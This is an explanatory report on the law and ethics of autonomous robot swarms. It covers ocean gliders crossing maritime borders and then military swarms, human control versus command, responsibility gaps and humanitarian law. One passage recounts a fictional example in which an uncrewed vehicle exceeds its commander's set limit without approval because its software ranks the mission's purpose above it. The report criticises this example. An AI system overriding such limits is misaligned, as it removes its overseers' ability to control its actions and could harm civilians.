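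Pollution rules can provide another legal route. UNCLOS requires governments to warn neighbours likely to be affected by pollution and to develop joint response plans. A joint plan could let either coastguard's drones cross the border to follow an oil slick. Such a plan would be much less useful to a university that only wants to study algae, and people may disagree over whether a particular flight is research or an emergency response.

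### Floats, seals and gliders

A quicker arrangement already exists for Argo, an international programme that has used thousands of drifting floats to measure the ocean since 2000. Under guidelines from the UN's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a country must be told in advance about any float launched on the high seas that might drift into its waters. The Argo Information Centre passes this information to a contact person in each country, as *The use of emerging autonomous technologies for ocean monitoring* (2025) explains.

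The university could send this kind of notice within minutes. It might describe the ten gliders, their sensors, their likely arrival time and the person who can recall them. But the Argo guidelines cover floats, which can't steer. The gliders would be steering towards the highest concentration of algae, so the university couldn't claim that they had drifted across the border.

Control also seems to affect how scientists treat animals that carry sensors. A tagged seal may collect data in several countries' waters. According to the 2025 study, researchers generally assume that nobody needs to approve this, because they don't control where the seal goes. The owners of a glider would expect to need a permit even if it recorded the same temperatures on the same route. The study found no explicit rule that settles whether the seal's data collection needs approval.

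A swarm makes this distinction harder to apply. People may choose the goal and the rules for steering, while the route depends on readings nobody has seen yet. The university chose to send machines that follow algae wherever the algae go, even though it didn't choose to enter its neighbour's waters on a particular day. Its position is therefore closer to a ship captain's than to that of a researcher studying a seal.

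The study recommends notification schemes like Argo's for underwater vehicles and drones, under which coastal states would receive regular updates and details of the vehicles' areas, aims and equipment. This would suit tracking a plume much better than applying six months in advance. But it could remove a coastal state's chance to refuse just as the machines are becoming able to seek out whatever is most interesting in its waters.

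One compromise would be to agree in advance which sensors may operate. One expert told the researchers that Argo floats may have to switch off some instruments when they enter certain countries' zones. Those countries might accept temperature readings but be more protective of data on marine life, nutrients or pollution. The university's gliders could cross with their thermometers on and their algae sensors off, but they would then be unable to track the plume.

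### What 46 experts reported

The 2025 study drew on interviews with 46 specialists in ocean science, technology and policy between March and December 2024. It grouped the legal obstacles they described into six areas:

| Area | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Operating and steering robots | It is unclear whether an underwater vehicle counts as a ship, a vehicle or a piece of equipment |
| Collecting data | Some countries require researchers to renew permits every six months |
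| Security | Civilian robots may record militarily sensitive data by accident |
| Protected areas and Indigenous rights | Surveys can disturb wildlife, and data can help outsiders exploit local fish |
| Tagging animals | Tagged animals carry sensors across borders without anyone's consent |
| Commercial use and intellectual property | Lawyers advise companies against sharing data because of the risk of lawsuits |

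The classification problem matters in practice because Article 20 of UNCLOS requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag when they pass through another country's territorial sea. Its drafters did not have two-metre gliders in mind, but if the rule applies, a glider would have to stay on the surface, where it can't propel itself in its normal way.

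Delays were a common complaint, and some permissions arrived after the research ship had left. Planning six months ahead is also impractical for studying a hurricane. The experts reported no such problems beyond national waters, where nobody had asked them for permits. But some expected new rules on genetic material to complicate their work.

These interviews help identify problems but don't measure how common each one is. The largest group of interviewees worked in universities and research institutes, which have an interest in easier permits. A coastal government might describe the same delay as the time it needed to find out what a foreign robot was recording. The study does report such concerns. It also discusses mandatory partnerships with local institutions, which can create useful collaborations as well as extra work.

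### Military uses of ocean data

Temperature and salinity affect how sound travels through water, so the same readings can help a scientist study currents and help a navy hide or find submarines. An observer can't tell from the equipment which purpose its owner has. The US Office of Naval Research funded the Monterey Bay experiment, in which researchers studied how cold water rises along the coast and developed methods for controlling groups of underwater robots.

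In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized a US Navy underwater glider in the South China Sea, off the Philippines, while the American ship that had launched it was trying to recover it. The Pentagon said the glider was lawfully collecting unclassified data about the water and was immune from seizure as US government property. China said its crew had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships. It returned the glider five days later.

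The dispute involved one glider with its ship close by. A swarm spread over hundreds of square kilometres would be harder to protect, and a country that found one member wouldn't know how many others were nearby or what they had recorded. An Argo-style notice could provide this information in advance, but a navy that wants to keep its survey secret won't send one.

The distinction between research and military surveying also affects whether a country needs consent. The United States maintains that military surveys in another state's exclusive economic zone are not marine scientific research and so don't need that state's consent, but China disagrees. If an ocean swarm's data goes to both a university and a navy, the coastal state has reason to doubt that a research permit covers both uses.

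The 2025 study recommends releasing some military data that would help climate and biodiversity research, but that wouldn't reassure a country worried about research data reaching the military. A permit could instead require researchers to give the coastal state a copy of all the readings and to say who else will receive them. UNCLOS already entitles coastal states to data from research in their zones, though a state can't easily check whether it has received everything.

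### Damage and who pays for it

Robots that only measure can still harm wildlife. The 2025 study mentions the disturbance that surveys can cause in marine protected areas and the chemicals that keep algae and barnacles off instruments. Managers still need surveys, because they have to know what lives in an area to protect it. A swarm might reduce the disturbance by finishing a survey sooner, or increase it if twenty machines do work that one could have done.

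Data can also cause harm after the robots have left. One expert in the study pointed out that a map of where fish are could help a large company catch them before a local community does. No limit on the robots' movements would prevent that. Protection would have to come from rules on who may see the map, or from publishing less precise locations.

It can be hard to establish who is liable when a swarm causes damage. In Monterey Bay, Teledyne Webb Research built the six inner gliders, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operated them, a program at Princeton steered them, and a team of scientists from several institutions chose the pattern. If a current had slowed one glider, and its neighbour had torn a fishing net while swinging wide to keep its distance, both gliders would have been working correctly.

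A fisherman whose net is torn by a glider needs to know whom to ask for compensation. UNCLOS makes states and international organisations liable for pollution damage from research done by them or on their behalf, but a torn net isn't pollution, and national laws vary. A coastal state could avoid much of the argument over liability by making one named organisation responsible for the whole group as a condition of the permit. That organisation could then recover the money from the manufacturer or the programmers if they were at fault.

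If twenty drones each spray a harmless amount of a chemical in the same bay, the total may poison it, even though each drone stays within its own permit. An environmental permit for a swarm should therefore limit the total amount released in an area as well as the amount each drone releases.

### Rules for the high seas, ships and drones

New rules are arriving for the high seas, autonomous ships and long-distance drones, but none of them is specifically about swarms.

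| Rules | Position in late 2026 | What they leave open for a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| High seas biodiversity agreement | In force since 17 January 2026 | Entry into another state's waters |
| Code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | Small research boats and gliders |
| US rule for drones beyond the operator's sight | Proposed; final version due by 7 December 2026 | The final terms for supervising many drones |

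The high seas agreement (the BBNJ Agreement) had 100 parties by 23 September 2026, and they will hold their first conference in January 2027, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The United States has signed the agreement but not ratified it.

The agreement matters most for robots that intervene in the environment. The National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026) explains that the agreement requires environmental impact assessments to meet common standards and be public, and lists marine carbon dioxide removal among the activities growing on the high seas. A swarm that spread minerals to absorb carbon could therefore need an assessment before it started. The assessment would have to consider the whole swarm, since one robot's load might have no measurable effect.

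Measurement can fall under the agreement too. Researchers who study marine organisms with possible commercial uses must notify other countries and share their findings, according to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* Ordinary seawater contains DNA shed by the animals living in it, so a bottle of water might count as a biological sample, according to the 2025 study. A boat that measured only temperature and kept no water would avoid this problem.

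The agreement wouldn't help the university follow its algae into a coastal state's waters. The Brussels Times' *New era in ocean protection* notes that the agreement excludes territorial waters and exclusive economic zones. If a plume drifted from the high seas towards a coast, the gliders would need the coastal state's consent to follow it into that state's exclusive economic zone.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that the agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. For now the code covers only large cargo ships that trade internationally, according to MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*.

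Under the code, a ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore. This is clear for one ship, but for twenty small boats that divide up a search among themselves, it would require either twenty masters or one person responsible for twenty vessels whose courses nobody had individually chosen. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, says that the agency had found in an earlier review that the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for autonomous decisions were unresolved.

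Current US rules for small commercial drones (Part 107) don't let one person fly more than one drone at a time, or fly beyond visual range, without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A survey company that wanted one pilot to map a slick with twenty drones would need a waiver, however well the drones coordinated. Drone shows rely on such waivers.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) describes this as a move from case-by-case exemptions to general standards for operators, identification and collision avoidance. The government's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs began reviewing the final version on 10 July, and the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

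The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some areas. A light aircraft near an oil spill might then have to avoid twenty drones that were constantly changing course. Many commenters feared that different rules in different places would confuse pilots. According to AVweb, a government watchdog also found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

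### Permission in advance or one action at a time

The drone proposal and the shipping code both replace some individual approvals with standing rules. Environmental permits could do the same for swarms by covering an area and a class of actions in advance, instead of requiring a decision on each intervention.

| | Area and class in advance | Each intervention |
|---|---|---|
| When people decide | Before launch | During the mission |
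| What they know | The likely conditions and the robots' test results | The particular place and object |
| Effect of a lost link | Work can continue within the terms | Work stops |
| Main risk | Conditions change, or small effects add up | Delays, or a tired reviewer approves everything |
| Best use | Measurement and low-risk actions | Rare actions that could cause lasting harm |

For measurement, advance permission is usually better than approving each action. The people in Monterey Bay made useful decisions about 14 patterns, and would have learned little from approving thousands of dives. A coastal state also gains more from a clear agreement on sensors, dates and data than from separate requests for each glider, because it has time to examine the agreement properly. An official who receives a request at three in the morning may approve it without examining it.

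When a swarm intervenes, for example by spraying an oil slick, waiting for a person to approve each patch can do damage because the slick keeps spreading. But the person may notice something nobody expected when the permit was written, such as a flock of seabirds resting on the oil. Approval of each spray is most valuable when such surprises are likely, a mistake would do lasting damage, and a delay would do little harm.

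Injecting starfish falls in between. An injection can't be reversed, but one mistaken injection does far less harm than a tank of dispersant in an oyster bed. It makes sense for a person to review every identification during trials, when nobody knows how often the software is wrong. Once the error rate on a reef is low and well measured, a permit could allow a fixed number of injections and require a person to review a sample of them before authorizing the next batch.

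Advance permission also depends on limits that the robots can stay within. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that telling software to be careful isn't enough, and in their design a good result elsewhere can't compensate for breaking a hard limit. For a sampling swarm, this means no amount of extra data would justify an unauthorised crossing. But a rules engine can block only the robot's own actions, so a current may still carry a glider over the border.

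A workable agreement for the university's gliders might cover a strip extending 30 kilometres into the neighbour's waters. It would allow temperature, salinity and algae readings for 48 hours after the first crossing, but no water samples. The university would send notice when it launched the gliders and again when each one crossed, share all the data, and accept liability for all the gliders. If a glider drifted out of the strip, it would switch off its sensors and report its position, and the university would send a boat to collect it.

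The two countries would have to negotiate those terms before the algae appeared, perhaps using the six-month procedure once to cover a whole season. If the university later wanted its robots to treat the algae with a chemical, it would need separate permission. The neighbour could insist that one of its officials approve each release, and the robots would then have to obey the stricter of the official's decision and the university's limits.

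## Arguments over how much human involvement is enough

Suppose a swarm finds 100 possible targets and one person has to approve an attack on each. At 20 seconds per target, the review takes about 33 minutes. A lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would cover almost 17 kilometres in that time. Ten reviewers could finish in three minutes and 20 seconds, but an army may not want to employ that many if it bought the swarm to save staff.

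Twenty seconds is also very little time to judge an attack. In *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sets out what a person in the loop has to assess. They must judge whether the target is legitimate, how reliable the intelligence is, and what the attack would achieve. They must also judge how many civilians it might harm, whether that harm would be proportionate, whether there is a less harmful way to do it, and whether it can wait. A reviewer with 20 seconds has less than three seconds for each of these seven questions.

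### One approval for many attacks

An officer can save time by approving more than one attack at once.

| Form of approval | What the officer examines | Time needed during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Every target | 33 minutes, though attacks can start after 20 seconds |
| Full batch | Every target, before giving one order | 33 minutes, with no attacks until the end |
| Sampled batch | Ten of the 100 targets | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
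| Class | A description, such as "rocket launchers in this valley before noon" | None |
| Mission | The goal, area, time and limits | None |

A single order to attack 100 targets can still be a decision about each attack, provided the officer has examined every target. But by the time the officer gives the order, the first image examined is 33 minutes old.

An officer might approve a batch of 100 targets after checking only a random sample of ten. If five of the 100 are mistakes, there is a 58% chance that the sample contains none of them. The officer could then approve five wrongful attacks without having looked at any of them.

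With class approval, the officer approves a description of targets. How well that approval covers each attack depends on how similar the targets are in the ways that matter. Incoming missiles are all dangerous and have nobody on board, so one decision can reasonably cover them all. Rocket launchers in a valley are less alike, because one may be parked beside a school. Omand draws a similar contrast between a sea mine in a declared minefield and an autonomous system in a crowded city.

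When humans approve a mission, even more goes unchecked. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, points out that legal advisers normally check an attack before launch, and that the operator of a drone or aircraft then checks whether anything has changed before the final strike. Delays, limited bandwidth and simple sensors make that last check harder with a swarm. If the swarm devises its own plan, nobody can guarantee beforehand that the plan will comply with the law of armed conflict.

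### The case for meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons want a standard called meaningful human control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace it to the fear that such weapons could operate over wide areas for long periods without a supervisor. From earlier research, they list four elements that most versions share:

- The operator has enough training and clear enough information to make informed decisions.
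- The operator can intervene effectively, and has time to understand the situation before doing so.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon predictable and reliable.
- People are accountable for the weapon from its design to its retirement.

The argument for human control is partly practical, since a person may notice something the designers never considered. It is also about fairness, since blaming an officer who could neither understand nor stop an attack is hard to justify. Without human control, there may therefore be nobody who can properly be held responsible for the deaths.

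An officer who lacks any one of understanding, time or the power to intervene may nominally supervise a weapon but does not control its attack. One officer may have plenty of time and a working stop button, but see only a red icon and have no idea what it represents. Another may have excellent video that arrives ten seconds late. A third may see a mistake developing but lose the radio link before the stop order gets through.

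The main weakness of meaningful human control as a standard is its vagueness. Verbruggen found that scholars use the term for a person's position in the loop, for the stages at which people can step in, for a legal device that keeps humans responsible, and for a design principle. Two governments could therefore both endorse the standard and disagree about whether the officer with the red icon has such control.

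### What control means for a swarm

Verbruggen avoids some of this confusion by defining "human control" as how much a person influences a mission's outcome. By that definition, control is a matter of degree, and people can exercise much of it before launch through legal reviews, testing and limits on area and time.

Before each new deployment of the American naval air defence system Aegis, commanders write rules for its use in particular situations, and someone has to insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. Operators of Patriot, another American air defence system, instead choose from several preset modes. Verbruggen cites an argument that Aegis therefore captures the commander's intent, while Patriot captures the intent of its designers and testers. Swarm playbooks have the same limitation as Patriot's preset modes.

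Swarms also raise a problem that single weapons don't. Verbruggen argues that nobody can command a swarm as such, because only the individual robots physically exist, and many ways of influencing the group work indirectly through them. This leaves two relationships to consider: between the person and the swarm, and between each robot and the group. A person may choose every target and still have little say over which robot attacks, from where and when.

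Verbruggen concludes that people need some control over a swarm after launch, because it can do many more things than a shell or a missile. But some researchers cited in the paper doubt that an operator could reliably abort a mission if the swarm started to behave dangerously.

These concerns apply most to decentralised swarms with emergent behaviour, as Verbruggen acknowledges. They apply less to a group like Auterion's three drones, whose operator assigned the objectives. An order to abort could also bypass the rules that hold the flock together if separate safety software on each drone disarmed its weapon, although the order would still have to reach each drone.

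### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong requirement and propose "meaningful human command" instead. They model it on mission command, an approach that goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of a mission and the result required, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. A machine would likewise work out how to achieve the result within the commander's intent. It could also divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines, as a swarm would need to.

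They object to control because it assumes fairly simple machines and close supervision. Supervision requires a radio link that an enemy can attack, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. Hälterlein observes a similar shift in military thinking towards less direct command, which he interprets as an attempt to keep the benefits of emergent behaviour while limiting its dangers.

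The proposal's only worked example is fictional. A commander asks an uncrewed ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, report any abnormal risk of detection, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the decision when the vehicle is partway round.

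The order is a good model because it specifies in numbers when the machine should consult a person. The ending is more worrying. The vehicle exceeds its limit because its software ranks the commander's purpose above it, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success. That is easy to accept when the result is a slightly longer drive. If an armed swarm lost its link and exceeded a limit on civilian harm for the same reason, the commander could only approve or condemn an attack that had already happened. Orders to machines would at least have to distinguish between limits the machine may exceed for the sake of the mission and limits it may never exceed.

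The story is also weak evidence. Robert Bunker had earlier assessed whether machines could satisfy four principles of mission command: shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. His answer was "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues use their story to change all four answers to "yes", though they qualify two. But they wrote the story, so the vehicle's success in it doesn't show that a real one would succeed. The story also involves neither a swarm nor an attack.

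### Are robots like subordinate commanders?

A human lieutenant uses knowledge that an order doesn't state. Told to reach the hospital quickly, a lieutenant knows not to drive through a crowd. Hepworth and colleagues expect a machine to have a "functional model" of the mission and its constraints, but they don't claim that it understands orders as a lieutenant does. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet measured, formalised or even defined what a machine understands when it works with people. They also accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't apply, because a robot can't trust its commander even if the commander has confidence in the robot.

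A bigger difference is that nobody can hold a robot responsible the way they can a lieutenant. A lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish one who obeys it. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads up to a machine's deployment, and that armed forces already have rules for holding people accountable within a unit.

Replacing people with machines removes links from the chain of command, even though a chain always remains. A commander and five squad leaders are six people who can question an order and answer for what they do. If five groups of robots replace the squad leaders, only the commander is left, possibly with more attacks to answer for. Comparing robots to subordinates is therefore a reason to give machines less discretion than people.

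The two standards are also closer than the debate suggests. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, says that meaningful human control allows drones to navigate, map and search autonomously, without a person directing every movement. Both camps want trained commanders, tested machines and clear limits. They mainly disagree about whether a person must be able to step in before a particular attack.

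### The argument from speed and jamming

Omand used to be more sceptical of autonomous weapons. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission, which concluded that nobody could program a lethal autonomous weapon for ground operations that would comply with the Geneva Conventions. In *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more*, also from 2014, he called on Britain to take a clear diplomatic position against developing such weapons.

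By June 2026 he had changed his mind. He argues that fast missiles and large swarms may leave only seconds to respond, and that jamming can cut the operator off altogether, so people will increasingly have to set the rules beforehand and supervise. He also thinks that recent AI could apply moral limits. He sees the seven questions a reviewer has to answer as weighted trade-offs, which a trained system could make using weights chosen by a commander. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying his interview with The Guardian, reports that he envisages six variables whose importance a person could adjust for each operation.

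Omand says the weights could be logged, which would make the machine's decision easier to reconstruct than one a soldier makes in three seconds under fire. If the machine gets it wrong, he would hold the commander who set the weights accountable.

A simple version shows what such a log could prove. Suppose the rule is to attack whenever

military value − 3 × expected civilian deaths > 0

and the target has a military value of 10. If the software expects two civilian deaths, the result is 10 − 6 = 4, so the drone attacks. If six people are in fact likely to die, the correct result is 10 − 18 = −8, and the drone should have held back. The log would show that the commander chose a weight of 3 and that the arithmetic was right. The mistake was in counting the people, which isn't something the commander set. The rule would also accept up to 33 expected deaths for a target valued at 100, unless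 the commander added an absolute limit.

Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls Omand's position absurd and dangerous. According to Vesti.bg, he says AI only processes data and can't distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether a loss of life is proportionate. Zee Talat, a researcher in Edinburgh, makes a different objection in Antena 3's *O problemă majoră de etică a războiului din Ucraina*, a Romanian account of another Guardian article. Talat argues that language models can't make moral decisions because they generate probable sequences of words, which isn't how people reason about right and wrong.

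Omand can partly answer Talat, since he doesn't claim that machines are moral agents, and a program that applies a commander's weights need not be a language model. Cole's objection is harder to answer because the weights are useless if the machine can't tell who is a civilian. Omand gives no test results on that point in his essay. He also says, without citing evidence, that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that use lethal force with no person in the loop. Vesti.bg notes that Omand has held senior posts in defence companies and advises an investment firm that backs cybersecurity businesses.

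### Accepting delay or choosing another weapon

The argument from speed is strongest in defence. If a warship detects 100 drones 5 kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second, its crew has 100 seconds before they arrive. If each approval takes 20 seconds, one person could approve the interception of only five. To survive, the crew needs some way to approve interceptions for a whole class of targets at once.

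An attacker usually has more choice about timing than a defender. Bombers parked at an airfield will often still be there after a 33-minute review, and a commander who can't wait can assign more reviewers or attack fewer targets. An army chooses how many targets to attack at once and how many people to assign to them, which counts against Omand's claim that nobody has chosen to remove people from these decisions.

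A person can sometimes choose a drone's target even if jamming later cuts the link. They can approve a particular vehicle while the link works, with a time limit on the approval, and the drone can guide itself to that vehicle after losing contact. This works only for targets that someone has already found. If a rocket launcher emerges from hiding after the link has failed, the commander has to wait, use a weapon with a human observer, or let the drone select the target.

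If the machine is not allowed to decide, the launcher may escape, and soldiers or civilians within its range may die. But military law and ethics already require commanders to forgo some useful attacks. Verbruggen's conclusion that swarms may not suit time-critical decisions also supports choosing another weapon, because an operator may be unable to correct a swarm quickly even when the radio works. The need for speed and the risk of jamming are therefore good reasons for automatic defence against missiles and drones, but much weaker reasons for letting a swarm search a town for people to attack.

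### When harm comes from the interaction

Suppose an officer approves an attack on a bridge by three drones, having checked that drones coming from the north will throw debris into the river. One drone fails, and the other two divide up its work as programmed. This sends one of them in from the south, and its explosion throws debris into a row of houses. The target was correct, but nobody chose the southern approach.

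Everyone involved has an excuse. The officer approved a lawful target, the engineers supplied the reallocation feature that the army had ordered, and the testers found that each drone met its specification. Longo describes this pattern of deflected blame and uses a classification by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci to separate four possible gaps in responsibility:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly be blamed for the damage.
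- **Moral accountability:** those involved can't explain why the drone came from the south.
- **Public accountability:** the residents get no explanation from the army.
- **Active responsibility:** before the attack, nobody was sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent the harm.

Better records could close the two gaps about explanation but not the last one. Closing that one requires someone whose job includes asking, before launch, what the swarm will do when a robot fails.

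In practice, the officer may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs blame for the failures of a larger system. Verbruggen warns that using many machines at once can weaken people's sense of responsibility, but also that it can be unfair to hold operators accountable for weapons they struggle to control.

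Longo suggests matching each role's responsibility to its actual ability and authority, and gives an example with four roles. Applied to the bridge, it would look like this:

| Role | Responsibility in Longo's example | Question about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Show uncertainty faithfully | Did the screen show that the route had changed? |
| Operator | Monitor the swarm and intervene | Was there time to stop the southern approach? |
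| Mission commander | Set objectives and acceptable risks | Did the order restrict the direction of attack? |
| Organisation | Provide training and procedures | Did anyone teach officers that routes could change? |

None of these roles covers the engineers who wrote the rule for replacing a lost drone. A swarm needs a fifth role for them, because their rule determined where the drone went. The engineers would have to document which parts of an approved attack the swarm can change, and the commander would be responsible for deciding whether to accept those changes. If the engineers had warned that the direction could change and the commander approved the attack without restricting it, the commander would bear most of the blame. If nobody had tested what happens when a drone fails, the blame would fall mainly on the organisation that deployed the swarm.

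### Control as a matter of working conditions

Longo's study reviews research on drone swarms that help people manage crises, such as by finding and prioritising casualties after a disaster. Its main contribution to this argument is to treat control as a result of how people work, so a person's presence is not enough. Longo takes four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues: the person needs to affect the outcome, have access to the relevant information, exercise self-control and have appropriate intentions.

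The information condition is hard to meet. In one study that Longo cites, drones' heart-rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and the drones produced no reading in a third of recordings. If the rescue screen shows such an estimate only as a green or red symbol, the operator can't see how uncertain it is. Longo recommends displaying conflicting data and uncertainty, and giving operators a practical way to challenge the software's output.

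Organisations can also weaken human control without changing the machine. Longo describes how a legal duty to supervise can be reduced to clicking a box on a screen. The law may require a human decision, but an operator who has clicked "confirm" 99 times and must write a report after every refusal has good reason to click it again.

Some designers want to measure an operator's brain activity, heart rate or eye movements and give the swarm more autonomy when the operator seems overloaded. This could prevent mistakes, but it might also take decisions away from people in the hardest cases, which are the ones they learn judgement from. Longo warns that employers could use the same measurements to rank or discipline staff.

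The study is a selective review of other people's research, with a focus on civil emergencies, and Longo calls its design recommendations working hypotheses. It doesn't establish how many decisions an operator can make well in an hour. An army could find out by slipping known mistakes into the queue and recording how many the reviewers reject. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes with two minutes per target but only three with 20 seconds, the faster review is a weaker safeguard, even though a person approves every attack in both cases.

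### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, has argued since 2020 that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He says they could kill a great many people, and no person would have enough control over them to keep civilians safe. A swarm that only scouts, or that needs a person's approval to attack, would not count.

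The proposal's strength is that it takes the number of drones into account. A single autonomous drone with a faulty camera may kill a few people before anyone notices, while a thousand with the same fault may do so all over a city at once. Calling such swarms weapons of mass destruction could also encourage governments to control exports and prepare for terrorist attacks.

It is harder to show that swarms are destructive enough to count as weapons of mass destruction. A United Nations commission defined these in 1948 as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus future weapons with comparable destructive effects. If each drone in a swarm the size of the Pyeongchang light show carried enough explosive to kill one person, and half of them succeeded, about 600 people would die. That would be an atrocity, but ordinary bombing has killed far more people, and bombers are not classed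 with nuclear weapons. Kallenborn can reply that swarms could grow much larger, and that a chemical weapon counts however few people it kills.

His definition also depends on software settings. Users can change these between flights, as with Scaleout's drone, so an inspector who examined the aircraft might not know whether the definition covered them. Chemical weapons raise a similar problem because some toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses, but a factory can't convert its stock into weapons by changing a setting. Autonomy also doesn't always make a weapon indiscriminate. A large, armed, fully autonomous swarm that intercepts other drones over the sea could pose little danger to civilians.

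The label could even increase the danger. A government that reserves the right to respond to weapons of mass destruction with nuclear weapons might feel pressure to respond to a swarm attack the same way. A narrower rule could address Kallenborn's concern about scale without that risk by limiting how many attacks on people a swarm may carry out under one approval. With a limit of five, a fault in the targeting software could cause at most five wrongful attacks before a person had to review the results, regardless of the swarm's size.

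## National rules and treaty talks on autonomous force

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to an officer who approves attacks on "rocket launchers in this valley before noon" whether the weapon is a howitzer or a swarm. Its main rules predate drone swarms and don't mention them. Governments have discussed in Geneva for more than ten years whether weapons that select their own targets need new rules, and armed forces have meanwhile written their own policies.

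### What the law requires before an attack

Many of the rules are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. Britain, China and Russia are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Four duties matter most for a swarm:

- **Distinction:** direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property.
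- **Proportionality:** don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution:** do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum.
- **Cancellation:** call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

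These duties fall on people, even when software makes the final selection. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation, which found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and its software had then selected a particular object, probably the propane tanks. The operators still had a duty to verify that there was a lawful target at the station.

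A person's approval doesn't satisfy the duty to verify a target if the information is bad. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, early in the war with Iran the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. An officer who approved a hundred targets in one order from the same records could repeat that mistake many times.

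### One attack or a hundred

The law requires weighing the expected civilian harm of "an attack" against its military advantage, but it doesn't specify whether launching a hundred drones is one attack or a hundred. The answer can change how the harm compares with the advantage. Suppose a swarm finds ten rocket launchers. Nine are in open fields, where no civilians are likely to die, and the tenth is beside a school, where 30 probably would. If striking all ten is one attack, the expected harm is 30 deaths for ten launchers, or three per launcher. If each strike is a separate attack, nine would probably cause no civilian deaths, and the tenth would probably kill 30 civilians to destroy one launcher.

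When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it would measure military advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts. An officer who took that view still couldn't ignore the school, because the duty of precaution requires the officer to avoid civilian harm where feasible, and leaving out the tenth launcher is feasible if someone has noticed the school.

The protocol also forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. Its drafters were thinking of bombers that flattened whole districts. A swarm that hits each vehicle precisely does much less damage to the streets between them, but an officer who approves "all military vehicles in the town" without considering what is next to each one is similarly treating separate objectives as one.

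### The duty to cancel

A large number of targets also makes it more likely that at least one attack will have to stop. Suppose an officer has properly checked 100 targets, and at each one there is a 2% chance that civilians will arrive in the next ten minutes and make the attack unlawful. If the arrivals are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one target is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, compared with 2% for a single target.

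If the radio link has failed, the officer may never learn that civilians have arrived. The duty to cancel applies when the problem "becomes apparent", so an officer who can't see a bus pull up might not have broken that rule. But the officer knew before launch that the link could fail, and the duty of precaution covers planning. The more convincing reading is that the plan must allow for changes, with a time limit or with drones that hold fire when they detect people nearby. If the risk in the example is constant over time, cutting the time limit from ten minutes to two lowers the chance of at least one unlawful attack from 87% to 33%.

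Parties to the protocol must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. For a swarm, lawyers would need test results for the whole group as well as for single drones.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive sets rules for designing, testing, approving and using autonomous weapons but, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, doesn't prohibit any type of them.

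The directive applies only to the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that no government-wide policy covers police or border forces. The directive also excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover a swarm that only searches.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The definition also covers weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a person "on the loop" still counts as autonomous, although that supervision can affect who has to approve it.

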